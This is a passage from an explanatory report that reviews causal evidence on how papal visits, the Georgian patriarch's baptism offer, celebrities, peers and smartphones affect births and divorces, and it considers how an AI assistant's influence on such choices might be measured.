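The same sermon can have opposite effects on births in different places. In Italy, abortion was legal and free in public hospitals, so a woman who had come to dread having one needed to avoid getting pregnant. In Latin America, abortion was illegal in every country at the time, so the pope's words could change behaviour mainly by discouraging contraception or encouraging marriage, both of which would raise births.

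The Italian study's finding on births is the most reliable of the three because it used official records and compared visited provinces with many unvisited ones. Iyer and colleagues found no significant rise in conceptions in the month of any visit, in Brazil or elsewhere. This does not fit well with the 1.6% rise in births that Bassi and Rasul found nine months after the 1991 visit, although a rise that small would be easy to miss.

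None of the studies shows that a papal visit changed how many children women had over their lives. In Brazil, the effect was on the timing of births, and in Italy it faded after 14 months. Iyer and colleagues found a longer effect but did not follow women to the end of childbearing. An AI assistant's influence might fade more slowly than that of a papal visit, which lasts only a few days, because people can ask an assistant for advice every evening.

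### The Georgian patriarch's godchildren

In October 2007 Ilia II, the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church, tried to raise his country's low birth rate by offering to personally baptise any third or later child born to a married Orthodox couple and become the child's godfather. The offer combined public approval, national attention and a personal bond with someone whom 94% of Georgians considered the most trustworthy man in the country, according to ISET's *Did the Patriarch Cause a Baby Boom in Georgia?* (2014).

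Births in Georgia rose from about 49,000 in 2007 to 57,000 in 2008 and 63,000 in 2009. The Church called it a miracle. Parents at a mass baptism told The Moscow Times (2012) that the patriarch had played an important part in their decision to have a third or fourth child. The head of the civil registry instead attributed the rise to people who had been out of work five years earlier but now had salaries and could afford to marry. The country's economy had grown by about 10% a year in 2006 and 2007.

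The timing gives some support to the registry's explanation. A couple who conceived because of the October announcement could not have had the baby before July 2008. But marriages rose by 19% in 2007, from 21,876 to 25,929, according to The Messenger's *Patriarch baptizes hundreds of newborns to encourage greater Georgian fecundity*. Most of that year had passed before the announcement, so births were likely to rise in 2008 anyway.

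#### No effect, or 17%?

Because the offer was only for Orthodox families, it created a natural experiment. *Does Religious Activity Affect Childbearing Decisions?* (Lanchava, 2014) used a household survey to compare births from 2000 to 2010 among Orthodox Georgians and other groups, mostly Armenians and Azerbaijanis. Lanchava found no sign that Orthodox births had risen more, either overall or for third and later children, and both estimates were slightly negative.

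However, Lanchava's data were too limited to rule out a large effect. The comparison group had only 389 mothers, and the two groups' birth rates had already diverged between 2004 and 2006, so the parallel-trends assumption was doubtful. He tried to correct for this by allowing each group its own trend. He estimated that the offer changed the share of families having a baby each year by −0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 3.3 points to a rise of 2.1. About 6.4% of the families had a baby in a typical year, so a 17% increase would be only 1.1 points, which is well within that range.

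In *Religiously inspired baby boom*, Chung, Deopa and colleagues (2025) estimated that the offer raised Georgia's total fertility rate by 17%, or 0.3 children per woman. *How the Church Turned Georgia's Fertility Crisis Around*, an article on the Australian religious site The Daily Declaration, puts their total at about 38,000 extra births between 2008 and 2013.

The national figure comes from a *synthetic control*, a weighted blend of other countries whose combined birth rate closely followed Georgia's before the offer. To take an invented example, if 60% of one country's rate plus 40% of another's matched Georgia's every year up to 2007, the same blend in later years would estimate what Georgia's rate would have been without the offer.

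A blend of this kind can allow for changes that affected all the countries, such as a worldwide recession. It cannot separate the patriarch's offer from other changes that happened only in Georgia at about the same time, including rapid job growth and the war with Russia in August 2008. Chung and colleagues therefore also compared Georgian women by religion, ethnicity and marital status. They found that the yearly birth rate of married Orthodox women rose by 3.5 percentage points, or 42%. According to The Daily Declaration, births also rose in regions the war had not touched, which makes the war an unlikely cause.

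But only 0.8 of those 3.5 points came from third births, even though the offer gave no reward for a first or second child. The patriarch's campaign may have made family life more attractive in general, and couples who wanted him as godfather to their third child may have hurried to have the first two. However, we would expect the same pattern if more people were marrying because they had found work. By May 2012 the patriarch had nearly 11,000 godchildren, far fewer than the estimated number of extra births, and some of their parents would have had a third child without him.

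The choice of comparison group may explain part of the disagreement. Lanchava points out that most Armenians and Azerbaijanis in Georgia live in their own regions and cannot read Georgian. They are therefore unlikely to have copied their Orthodox neighbours, but are also a poor guide to how Orthodox families would have behaved without the offer. In the University of Puget Sound's *Patriarchs, Proclamations and Procreation, or What Professors Do on Their Sabbaticals* (2020), an economist describing another project proposed adding ethnic Georgian Muslims. They would be a better match because they share an ethnicity with most of the Orthodox but could not take up the offer.

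Even the national birth rate and the number of births are uncertain. *Population Dynamics*, from Georgia's statistics office, Geostat, gives two versions of the total fertility rate, and Geostat had to reconstruct the population of earlier years to calculate them. The civil registry recorded a rise in births from 41,434 in 2005 to 48,026 in 2007, while Geostat's figures never fell below 46,000 in those years. If parents were becoming more likely to register their babies, some of the recorded growth before the offer was not a real increase in births.

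The patriarch probably persuaded some couples to have a third child. But the 17% is better understood as an estimate of everything unusual that happened to Georgian births after 2007, and his offer is one of several possible causes.

The boom did not last, although the mass baptisms continued. The number of babies born in Georgia has been falling since 2014, according to *The impact of COVID-19-related restrictions on pregnancy and abortion rates*. Ilia had well over 50,000 godchildren by November 2025, according to OrthoChristian's *Patriarch of Georgia gains 700 more Godchildren at 72nd mass Baptism* (2025). He died in March 2026, and his successor, Shio III, has kept up the tradition.

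### Celebrities

There is little causal evidence on whether celebrity weddings, divorces and births influence other people's decisions to marry, divorce or have children. *Celebrity culture and demographic change* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2018) cites a survey in which 74% of American adults knew about Angelina Jolie's preventive mastectomy three weeks after she wrote about it. Fans can also form one-sided bonds with stars, which psychologists call *parasocial relationships*. In the week after Jolie and Brad Pitt announced their separation, about a third of 3,414 tweets about the couple expressed sincere sadness. Neither figure measures whether people copy what celebrities do.

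Grol-Prokopczyk asked whether celebrities had helped make it acceptable to have children outside marriage. The share of American births to unmarried women rose from 3.8% in 1940 to 40.8% in 2009. She suggested that frequent news about unmarried celebrity parents might have made the choice seem common and therefore normal, and that happy pictures of them might have made it look desirable.

She coded every story about celebrity pregnancies and babies on the covers of *People* magazine from 1974 to 2014. *People* was for years the most widely read magazine in the United States, with about 40 million readers an issue. Its covers consistently presented pregnancies outside marriage very positively. Over time, celebrity couples expecting a baby became more likely to announce an engagement instead of marrying before the birth.

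However, births outside marriage were less common among celebrities than among Americans as a whole. Grol-Prokopczyk found the reverse only among white people who had attended college, so she thinks celebrity news is most likely to have had an effect on this group.

She acknowledges that her findings do not support strong causal claims. No data set records which Americans read celebrity news over those 40 years and whether they later had children outside marriage. Baby stories became much more frequent only from about 2000, after births outside marriage had been rising for decades. Coverage in *People* may have reflected readers' attitudes as much as it changed them.

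#### Do fans want families like their idols'?

In July 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life, made the bolder claim, in *Can Celebrities Solve Our Fertility Crisis?*, that celebrities' family choices "actually [move] the needle" on what other people want. The claim is based on a survey of 4,784 Americans aged 18 to 50, which Stone and Foreshaw Brookes (2026) describe in *The Demographic Dead End*. Stone also co-wrote the 2025 study of Georgia.

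The researchers surveyed people about which public figure they most admired, then looked up how many children that person had. For each extra child the figure had, admirers wanted up to 0.15 more children. The link was stronger among women.

People choose whom to admire, however, and someone who wants a big family may be drawn to a star who has one. Fans of different stars also differ in age, income and religion. The Daily Wire's *America Needs More Famous Families* reports that admirers of the singer Billie Eilish, who has no children, wanted 2.1 children on average. Adjusting for the fans' characteristics lowered the figure to 1.72. That drop of 0.38 is more than twice the supposed effect of a celebrity having one more child.

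The published estimates for respondents under 30 adjust for education, income, sex, age and other factors, but not for religion. In the same survey, young people who attended religious services wanted about 2.7 children, while those who never attended wanted about 2. If religious people tend to admire public figures with large families, some of the apparent influence of celebrities is an effect of religion. Many fans also may not know how many children their idol has.

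The link also largely disappeared for intentions, which are closer to behaviour. Among couples who had fewer children than they wanted, the relationship between how many children an admired celebrity had and whether the couple intended to have another was weak and not statistically reliable. Stone and Foreshaw Brookes conclude that admiring someone with children is not enough to change what people intend to do.

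A claim about Japan has even less support. Foreshaw Brookes (2026), in *Japanese culture change coincides with fertility decline*, notes that Japanese and American birth rates began to diverge in 1985, a year after satellite television expanded and "idol" culture grew. He suggests that Japanese pop idols may have deprived the country of visible examples of family life, because they keep their romantic lives secret while encouraging fans to feel close to them. But since the idols reached the whole country, the timing alone can't separate their influence from that of anything else that changed in Japan in the mid-1980s.

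## Friends, relatives and colleagues

Most people soon hear when a sister is pregnant or a close friend has left her husband, and they see what happens afterwards, such as how tired the new parents are or whether the friend seems happier living alone. Social scientists call it a *peer effect* when someone has a child or divorces and this changes what the people around them do.

Peer effects could make any influence on family life larger than it first appears. If an assistant persuades one woman to divorce and her example persuades a friend, the advice has led to two divorces. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because friends tend to lead similar lives even when they don't influence each other.

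### How one couple's choice could affect another's

McDermott, Fowler and Christakis (2013), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do, Unless Everyone Else Is Doing It Too*, note that a divorce may show friends that life after marriage is bearable, or that separating is harder than they expected. The same divorce could therefore lead one couple to separate and another to stay together.

A choice also looks more normal when many people nearby have made it. *Breaking-up and breaking the norm* cites research on Americans who had immigrated as children from European countries where divorce was rare. They were less likely to divorce if they lived near many people of the same origin, even after the researchers accounted for income and education.

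Balbo and Barban (2014), in *Does Fertility Behavior Spread among Friends?*, emphasise the company friends can give each other as parents. The first woman in a group to have a baby may see less of her friends, who still go out in the evenings. If they have babies at about the same time, they can share worries and advice, and nobody is left out. Someone thinking of leaving a marriage may similarly find it easier if a friend has already left one and can offer support.

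Other people can also apply pressure, as when parents ask for grandchildren. Sometimes their influence is more emotional. *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important than their networks in predicting fertility preferences* gives the example of people who feel broody after spending time with cute children.

Friends and relatives can slow change as well as spread it. In PRB's *Family, Friends Help Shape Childbearing Choices* (2014), the demographer Laura Bernardi says social interactions regulate how fast behaviour changes in a society.

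### Divorce in Framingham

The best-known evidence on divorce among friends comes from a study of heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study began examining residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948 and added their children and the children's spouses in 1971. Staff kept a list of each participant's relatives and friends so they could trace people who moved away. Many of those friends were also in the study, so McDermott and colleagues could follow both the friendships and the marriages of about 5,000 people in the younger group for 32 years.

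People were 75% more likely to have been divorced if a direct contact other than their spouse had been, and 33% more likely if a friend of a friend had been. There was no link for contacts three steps away. This shows that divorces cluster in social networks, but not that people influenced each other to divorce.

The researchers therefore checked whether people who had not divorced by one examination had done so by the next, usually a few years later. Those who had named a friend who was already divorced were 3.7 times as likely to divorce, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 7.5 times. If 2 in 100 people would otherwise have divorced between examinations, the estimate means about 7 in 100 with a divorced friend would, but the true number could be from 3 to 15. The estimate is imprecise partly because participants had an average of only 0.24 friends in the study.

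McDermott and colleagues found no significant link between a person's divorce and earlier divorces among their siblings, neighbours or co-workers. The link with friends' divorces was weaker for people with more children, and it was not significant for those with three.

### Births among friends, siblings and colleagues

Balbo and Barban used a national survey that followed American teenagers into adulthood. Their sample was 1,726 women, of whom 820 had a first child before the survey ended, when they were about 30. In their early twenties, the women answered questions about ten former schoolmates also in the survey. This gave the researchers 1,357 pairs of friends and 5,899 pairs who had attended the same school but were never friends.

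In the researchers' preferred model, births to friends had a significant effect on a woman's own first birth, but births to other schoolmates did not. If young women from the same school had babies at similar ages only because they grew up in the same place, births to both groups should predict her first birth equally well.

The size of the effect depends on how likely a woman already was to have a baby. If her chance of a first birth in a given month was 4 in 1,000, the model implies that it rose to about 6 in 1,000 after a friend became a mother. The effect was strongest in the second year after the friend's baby was born, when the chance was about 7 in 1,000. The effect was significant only for pregnancies that the women said they had intended, which makes sense if friends mainly influence decisions to have a baby. However, the women reported their intentions after the birth, and some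 may have misremembered an unplanned pregnancy as intended.

Siblings seem to respond sooner. Lyngstad and Prskawetz studied more than 110,000 pairs of siblings in Norway's population registers. According to Balbo and Barban's summary, a sibling's baby strongly raised the rate of first births, especially within the first year, but had almost no effect on second births.

*Explaining Residential Clustering of Large Families* (Bergsvik, Cools and Hart, 2023) reports that Pink, Leopold and Engelhardt found a similar effect among colleagues in Germany, where people were more likely to become parents after a colleague had a child. Swedish and Dutch workplace studies also found that births encouraged more births, but in Denmark the average effect was negative, perhaps because some women wait when a colleague is already on leave.

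Most of these results concern when people have a first child, not how many children they have in total. One exception is Kuziemko's study of 8,000 American families, which McDermott and colleagues cite. It found that people whose siblings had children went on to have more children in total.

### Friends who were already alike

Friends' lives can follow the same course even if neither friend influences the other. One reason is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to become friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both then gain weight. Friends also share surroundings, so a local factory closure could strain several marriages in the same circle at once.

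Shalizi and Thomas's *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. But the two boys may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. An onlooker would see the same two jumps in each case, but holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example was the cause.

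To apply this argument to divorce, suppose some people have little patience with an unhappy marriage, a trait researchers haven't measured. If Joey divorces, he is more likely to be one of those people. Since friends tend to be alike, his friend Ian is then more likely to be one too, and so more likely to divorce later. Joey's divorce therefore predicts Ian's even if Ian never hears about it.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that researchers cannot separate influence from this kind of hidden similarity just by observing who is friends with whom and what each person does. Following people for longer doesn't help. Researchers need to measure the traits that matter, or make strong assumptions about how those traits work.

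#### How well does the Framingham result hold up?

McDermott and colleagues tried to answer this objection by using the direction of friendships. Suppose Anna names Beth as a friend, but Beth doesn't name Anna. If friends influence each other, Beth's divorce should affect Anna more than Anna's would affect Beth, whereas a factory closure should affect both equally. The researchers found a larger increase when people had named the divorced friend themselves (270%) than when only the friend had named them (80%, which was not significant). But the margin of error for the second figure runs from −40% to 310%, which includes the first figure, so the difference could be chance.

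The logic also has a flaw. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and still found that the link was stronger in one direction. This can happen if people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and if the hidden trait has a larger effect at some levels than at others. McDermott and colleagues reply that nobody knows how common these conditions are, and that the method correctly detected influence in other simulations.

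They also calculated how strong a hidden trait would have to be to explain their result. Let the trait multiply the risk of divorce by *R*, and let it be present in a share *p* of people with a divorced friend and a share *q* of everyone else. Without any influence between friends, the first group would be

[1 + (*R* − 1)*p*] / [1 + (*R* − 1)*q*]

times as likely to divorce. If the trait triples the risk and is present in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, this comes to 2.6 / 1.4, or about 1.9. Dividing the observed 3.7 by 1.9 leaves about 2.0. The increase would then be about 100% instead of 270%, and it would no longer be statistically significant.

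If a hidden trait tripled the risk of divorce, and everyone with a divorced friend had it but nobody else did, it would still leave a 23% increase unexplained. No single trait of that strength could therefore explain the whole estimated increase of 270%. But several hidden traits could act together, and the estimate may be far too high.

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher tested this kind of network method by applying it to things that teenagers can't catch from friends, and reported that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread. McDermott and colleagues answer that these effects were smaller than those for obesity and smoking, weren't statistically significant by the usual standard and failed the test for hidden traits. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the method finds contagion everywhere, but it doesn't show that the estimate for divorce is the right size.

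Balbo and Barban's comparison with schoolmates accounts better for shared surroundings than for people's tendency to befriend those like themselves. Friends were more alike than other schoolmates: 82% of pairs of friends were of the same race, compared with 72% of other pairs. As young adults, friends were also nearly twice as likely to live in the same small census area. Balbo and Barban tried to allow for this by modelling friendship and motherhood together, but they had to assume that living near each other affects whether two women are friends and not when they have children. That assumption would fail if, for example, two women who never left their neighbourhood both became mothers early because of life there.

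### Births that happen by chance

A more convincing test would use births unrelated to a family's character or surroundings. Hart and Cools (2019), in *Identifying interaction effects using random fertility shocks*, found such births in Norway's population registers. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are about 5 percentage points more likely to have a third than parents of a boy and a girl, because many want one of each. The children's sex is a matter of chance, so if people whose sibling's first two children are the same sex also have more children, the likely reason is the extra births in the sibling's family. Hart and Cools made a similar comparison using siblings who had twins at their second birth.

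In an ordinary comparison, people had about a tenth of a child more if their sibling had a third child. The estimates based on chance were much less clear:

| Who might be influenced | Ordinary comparison | Sibling's children of the same sex | Sibling had twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firstborn men | 0.11 | 0.23 (±0.31) | 0.07 (±0.15) |
| Secondborn men | 0.07 | 0.04 (±0.31) | −0.04 (±0.13) |
| Firstborn women | 0.12 | 0.36 (±0.35) | 0.03 (±0.14) |
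| Secondborn women | 0.11 | 0.08 (±0.29) | 0.01 (±0.12) |

Only the estimate of 0.36 for firstborn women is statistically significant, and one significant result in eight could easily be due to chance. But seven of the eight margins of error are too wide to rule out a real effect of a tenth of a child. Twins may also be a poor test of whether one person's baby encourages others to have one, since watching a sister cope with twins could put them off.

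Bergsvik and colleagues used the same two chance events to study neighbours. They found that a woman's third child had no significant effect on how many children young women living nearby had six years after her second birth. Twins made families slightly more likely to move, mostly over short distances, and these families ended up in areas with more large families. So large families live near each other partly because of where they choose to live. But the study may miss some influence, because families who move can lose touch with their old neighbours.

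People from large families tend to have more children themselves, but growing up with an extra sibling does not always have this effect. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* describes Swedish research in which people who had an extra sibling because of a twin birth did not have more children. In Norway, an extra sibling led men to have more children and women to have fewer, possibly because daughters had seen how hard it was for their mothers to combine work with a large family.

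The best evidence for a peer effect on births comes from *Family, Firms, and Fertility* (Buyukkececi, Leopold and colleagues, 2020), which combined Dutch data on siblings and co-workers. Suppose Anna works with Bea, and Bea's sister Carla has a baby. Anna has never met Carla, so if Carla's baby makes Anna more likely to have one, the influence probably passed through Bea. Bergsvik and colleagues report that the study found people were more likely to become parents after a birth to a colleague's sibling or a sibling's colleague. The Society Pages' *Siblings and Coworkers as Fertility Influencers* (2020) describes this as new evidence that both siblings and co-workers affect people's decisions.

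This design removes most, but not all, of the problem of people choosing friends like themselves. Anna, Bea and Carla may live in the same town, where a new nursery could encourage all three to have children.

The Dutch and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict. The Norwegian studies examined the effect of someone else's third child, while the research on friends and siblings found the clearest effects on first births. A childless person may learn much more from a sister's first baby than from her third. So births among friends, relatives and colleagues probably affect when someone starts a family, but it is less certain that they affect how many children that person has. The evidence for divorce is weaker than for births, because the Framingham study had no chance event that could separate people's influence on each other from their existing similarities.

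### The social multiplier

If peer effects are real, a change in one person's decision leads to changes among their friends, and then among their friends' friends. Economists call this amplification a *social multiplier*.

Suppose an influence directly causes *F* extra divorces, and each extra divorce causes a further *b* divorces among peers on average. The first round of peer effects adds *bF* divorces. Each of these again causes *b* more, which adds *b*²*F*, and so on. The total is

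*F* + *bF* + *b*²*F* + *b*³*F* + … = *F* / (1 − *b*), provided that *b* is between 0 and 1.

For 1,000 extra divorces, the rounds look like this:

| | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Friends | 100 | 300 |
| Friends of those friends | 10 | 90 |
| All later rounds | 1 | 39 |
| Total | 1,111 | 1,429 |

The multiplier is therefore about 1.11 if *b* is 0.1 and 1.43 if *b* is 0.3. Even the larger multiplier increases the direct effect by less than half, so peer effects can't make a negligible influence large.

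The Framingham study gives a rough idea of *b* for divorce. Suppose each divorce affects three married friends, each of whom would otherwise have a 2% chance of divorcing over the next few years. If that chance rises by 270%, to 7.4%, the three friends have 0.16 extra divorces between them, so *b* is 0.16. Across the margin of error, *b* ranges from 0.04 to 0.39. If the true increase is only 100%, as it would be with the hidden trait described above, *b* is 0.06 and the multiplier is 1.06.

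The formula fails if *b* is 1 or more, because the sum then grows without limit. In reality, *b* would fall as people ran out of married friends. In a close group it can fall much earlier, because one divorce may reach the same few friends by several routes. The formula also assumes that influence is equally strong in every round, but a couple with three children may respond less than a childless one. If *b* is negative, as the Danish workplace results suggest it might be for births, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

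The problem of timing also applies to births. In the example based on Balbo and Barban, a friend's baby adds about 2 first births a month per 1,000 childless friends, or about 7 per 100 over three years. If all those friends would have had a child later anyway, *b* is 0.07 for births in those three years but zero for their lifetime number of children.

National figures alone aren't enough to work out the multiplier. In 2013 Denmark abolished a six-month waiting period for uncontested divorces. The divorce rate jumped as couples divorced sooner, then settled about 10% higher than before the reform, according to *Breaking-up and breaking the norm*. That lasting rise could be 9% from the reform directly and 1% from peer effects, if *b* was 0.1, or 7% and 3%, if *b* was 0.3.

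Peer effects are also easy to count twice. La Ferrara and colleagues compared whole areas of Brazil with and without Globo's signal, so their estimate already includes women who had fewer children because their friends did. Multiplying it by 1.43 would exaggerate the effect of the novelas. A national estimate needs the multiplier only if it starts from direct effects on individual users. A trial that measures those effects has to allow for users influencing people in the comparison group.

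### What friends don't see

Friends who see a couple divorce usually don't know about the conversation with an assistant that came before it. Because the chat is private, other couples don't learn from it that someone else has had the same doubts, so it does little to make divorce look normal to them unless the user talks about it. An assistant can provide information and encouragement, but it can't look after the children for an afternoon or go through early parenthood alongside someone.

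Peer effects can still begin once the user acts. If a woman divorces her husband after talking to an assistant, her friends may respond as they would to any other divorce, even if they don't know why she left.

Widespread use of the same assistant could also make peer effects harder to measure. If two friends separately ask it about their marriages and both decide to leave, the second divorce may look like a response to the first, although the assistant influenced both. A researcher who attributed both divorces to the assistant, and then applied a peer-effect multiplier estimated from such pairs of friends, would count some divorces twice.

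## Smartphones and time spent with other people

The average time Americans aged 15 to 19 spent with friends outside work and class fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024. Phones could lower the birth rate, even without any message about how many children to have, if people stay in with them instead of going out. This is *displacement*, in which a technology takes up time or attention that would otherwise have gone to other people.

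*Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) uses AT&T's exclusive deal to sell the iPhone from June 2007 to February 2011 to test whether smartphones had such an effect. AT&T's mobile broadband covered all of South Dakota and none of Montana.

### Covered and uncovered counties

Myers and Hooper treated 914 counties as exposed to the iPhone because AT&T covered more than 90% of their residents at the end of 2010. They used the 1,399 counties where AT&T covered less than 10% as controls and left out the 794 in between. They counted 2008 as the first year the iPhone could have affected births, because pregnancy lasts nine months.

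Between 2007 and 2011 the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and 13.8% in the control counties. But on average, 66% of a covered county's residents lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in a control county, so there was little reason to assume that birth rates in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the coverage.

The researchers used two methods to make the comparison fairer. *Entropy balancing* gives more weight to control counties that resemble the covered ones, here in how urban they were, the size of their Black and Hispanic populations and how they voted in 2008. *Synthetic difference-in-differences* weights the control counties so that their births before 2008 follow the same trend as births in the covered counties. This method is similar to the blend of countries that economists used to study Georgia's baby boom.

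| Age | Change in births, entropy balancing | Change in births, synthetic method |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

For women under 25, the second method gives an effect about twice as large as the first. Myers and Hooper attribute the difference to how each method handles a relative decline in births that began in the covered counties in 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale. They trust the synthetic method more.

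### A third to a half of the decline?

The study became famous for its estimate that the iPhone explains 33 to 52% of the decline in the general fertility rate. The estimate covers only 2007 to 2011, when the rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women, from about 69. Myers and Hooper attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that 6.2 drop to the iPhone. This is 3 to 5% of the 2007 rate, compared with a total decline of about 9%.

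The iPhone's estimated share of the decline is 20 to 35% among women under 30. The national figure is higher because it also includes women aged 30 to 44. Their birth rate rose from 50.4 to 50.8, but the researchers estimate that it would have reached at least 52.2 without the iPhone. These women were about half of all women aged 15 to 44, so they account for roughly 30% of the births that the iPhone supposedly prevented.

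A test on rival carriers suggests that the estimates for older women are also the least reliable. Verizon and Sprint did not sell the iPhone in these years, and sold no Android smartphones until late 2009. If the iPhone was the cause, their coverage should have made no difference to births in 2008 and 2009. It made no significant difference among teenagers. But at ages 20 to 24, births fell by about 3% more where Sprint had coverage, which is close to the lower estimate for the iPhone. At ages 25 to 39, births fell by 3 to 5% more where Verizon had coverage.

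Myers and Hooper describe these tests as null in their abstract and claim in a ProMarket article that the rivals' coverage "did nothing to births". They acknowledge the exceptions in the paper's appendix and base their main claims on women under 25. The estimate of 33 to 52% therefore depends partly on results that they treat with caution.

The paper also includes a placebo test, which repeats the analysis as if the iPhone had come out in earlier years. The same kind of test had undermined the study of *16 and Pregnant*. The synthetic method mostly passed, but with entropy balancing, the largest false effect was bigger than the real effect for 2008 in five of the six age groups.

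Phillip Levine, who co-wrote the *16 and Pregnant* study, described the iPhone as an example of the social influences that have lowered births, according to Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026). Theodore Joyce, one of his critics in that earlier dispute, was not convinced by the new research and pointed out that teenage births had been falling since the 1990s, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

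### Cities and the recession

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jenn Dowd objects that AT&T did not choose its coverage areas at random. Median household income was about $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,000 in the control counties. The Great Recession began in December 2007, just as the iPhone's effect was supposed to appear, and the housing crash hit cities especially hard. Tests with false launch dates can't detect this problem, because they use only data from before the recession.

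Myers and Hooper adjusted for unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices. In one version of their analysis, they also controlled for anything that affected a whole state equally in a given year. Dowd replies that the same economic shock could affect births differently in a rich city and a poor rural county, which these adjustments would miss.

Weighting the control counties helps only if some of them resemble the covered ones, and few did. If the weights *w* add up to 1, the effective number of counties is 1 divided by the sum of *w*². Four counties with equal weights have an effective number of 4. If one has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the effective number is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, because the result depends mostly on one county. With entropy balancing, the 1,399 control counties had an effective number of only 77.

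The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics cites official figures showing that the total fertility rate fell by 12% in rural counties and 18% in large metropolitan ones between 2007 and 2017. Phones may have caused some of that gap, but any other reason for births to fall faster in cities would also look like an effect of the iPhone.

The researchers replied to Dowd that random assignment would be better and promised a revision. They said that new checks, including one that lets birth trends vary with population density, had given reassuring results. Those checks could answer the most serious objection to the study, but they are not in the June 2026 paper.

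### Few owners and few apps

People in an area with coverage did not necessarily own an iPhone. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen notes that only 1.6% of American adults had an iPhone subscription in 2008, 3.6% in 2009 and 5.5% in 2010. He doesn't see how so few phones could explain a third or more of a national decline in fertility.

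Myers and Hooper consider a similar objection in their paper. In a survey from May 2011, about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone, which they scale up to 14.0% and 15.2% in covered counties. If couples form at random, the chance that at least one partner has an iPhone is

1 − (1 − 0.140)(1 − 0.152) = 0.27.

By 2011, the estimated fall in births at that age was between 3.7% and 10.1%. If the entire fall occurred among the 27% of couples with an iPhone, their births would have fallen by 14% to 37%. That would be a very large effect, but the researchers argue that phones also affect people who don't own one. If several people in a group of friends stop organising parties, the others also have fewer chances to meet a partner.

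The same calculation gives a much less believable result for the first two years. Using only births up to 2009, the synthetic method still finds a fall of about 6% among teenagers. Suppose 3% of teenagers in covered counties had an iPhone when those babies were conceived, nearly twice the share of adults who had one in 2008. Then about 6% of couples would include an owner, and those couples would have to stop having babies almost entirely to account for the whole fall. Otherwise, most of the effect must have been on people without an iPhone.

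Early iPhones also offered fewer reasons to stay at home than later models. Dowd points out that the first model had no App Store, which opened in July 2008, and that its connection was too slow for streaming video. Instagram launched in October 2010, and Snapchat came out after AT&T's exclusive deal had ended.

The largest effect was among teenagers, which is also odd because the first iPhone cost $499 plus at least $60 a month for two years. Myers and Hooper suggest that teenagers responded more strongly to the phones around them, which is possible because many teenage pregnancies are unintended and depend on chance meetings. But births fell by similar amounts among married women (3.9%) and unmarried women (4.3%). If the iPhone reduced births mainly by keeping people from meeting partners, births should have fallen less among married women. The researchers also found no effect among Black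 women, which they admit is hard to explain.

### Teenagers moving online together

In *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) argue that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are, so once enough of them socialise by phone, the rest follow. This explanation does not depend on the iPhone itself.

In their model, *m* is the share of young people who socialise by phone. Going out is worth *α*(1 − *m*) + *θ*, where *α* is the value of having others to meet and *θ* is a person's taste for company. Socialising by phone is worth *β* + *δm* − *p*, where *β* is the phone's basic usefulness, *δ* is the value of having others on it and *p* is its price. The chance of conception is proportional to 1 − *m*, the share who meet in person.

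In the researchers' illustration (*α* = 1, *β* = 1.5, *δ* = 2), a teenager with *θ* = 0 who faces a price of 2 goes out if nobody else is on the phone, because going out is worth 1 to her and the phone −0.5. If everyone else is on the phone, she stays in, because going out is worth 0 and the phone 1.5. Either habit can therefore last. As the price falls, the people who care least about company switch to the phone first, which leaves fewer people for the others to meet. With the illustration's range of tastes, going out collapses once the price drops just below 1.5. A small change in price can cause a sudden change in behaviour, and taking away one teenager's phone would not get her friends to go out again.

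Teenage births started to fall faster in many countries at about the same time. In 19 rich countries, the typical yearly decline steepened from 2.2% before smartphones arrived to 6.9% a few years afterwards. Data from a wider sample of 128 countries, adjusted for each country's overall birth trend, show a clear acceleration in the decline among teenagers, a smaller one at ages 20 to 24 and almost none among women over 25. The decline also accelerated in Australia, which avoided the recession. The international pattern makes a purely American cause unlikely, but other things besides smartphones also spread around the world in those years.

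Hudson and Moscoso Boedo date the tipping point in the United States to 2006–07, when the share of teenagers with any kind of mobile phone passed half. Counting all mobile phones avoids Cowen's objection about the small number of iPhones. However, ordinary mobile phones also worked on other networks, so this account doesn't readily explain why births fell faster where AT&T had coverage.

To estimate the causal effect, the researchers used the fact that hills and mountains make networks more expensive to build. Teenage births fell less in counties where rugged terrain had held back 4G coverage. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, the fall between 2003 and 2018 was almost 10 points larger. But rugged counties are also poorer, and adjusting for income shrinks the estimate by about 65%. The researchers leave income out because better networks may themselves raise incomes. That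 concern is reasonable, but without the adjustment, the result depends on terrain having no effect on births through poverty, apart from any that comes from worse networks.

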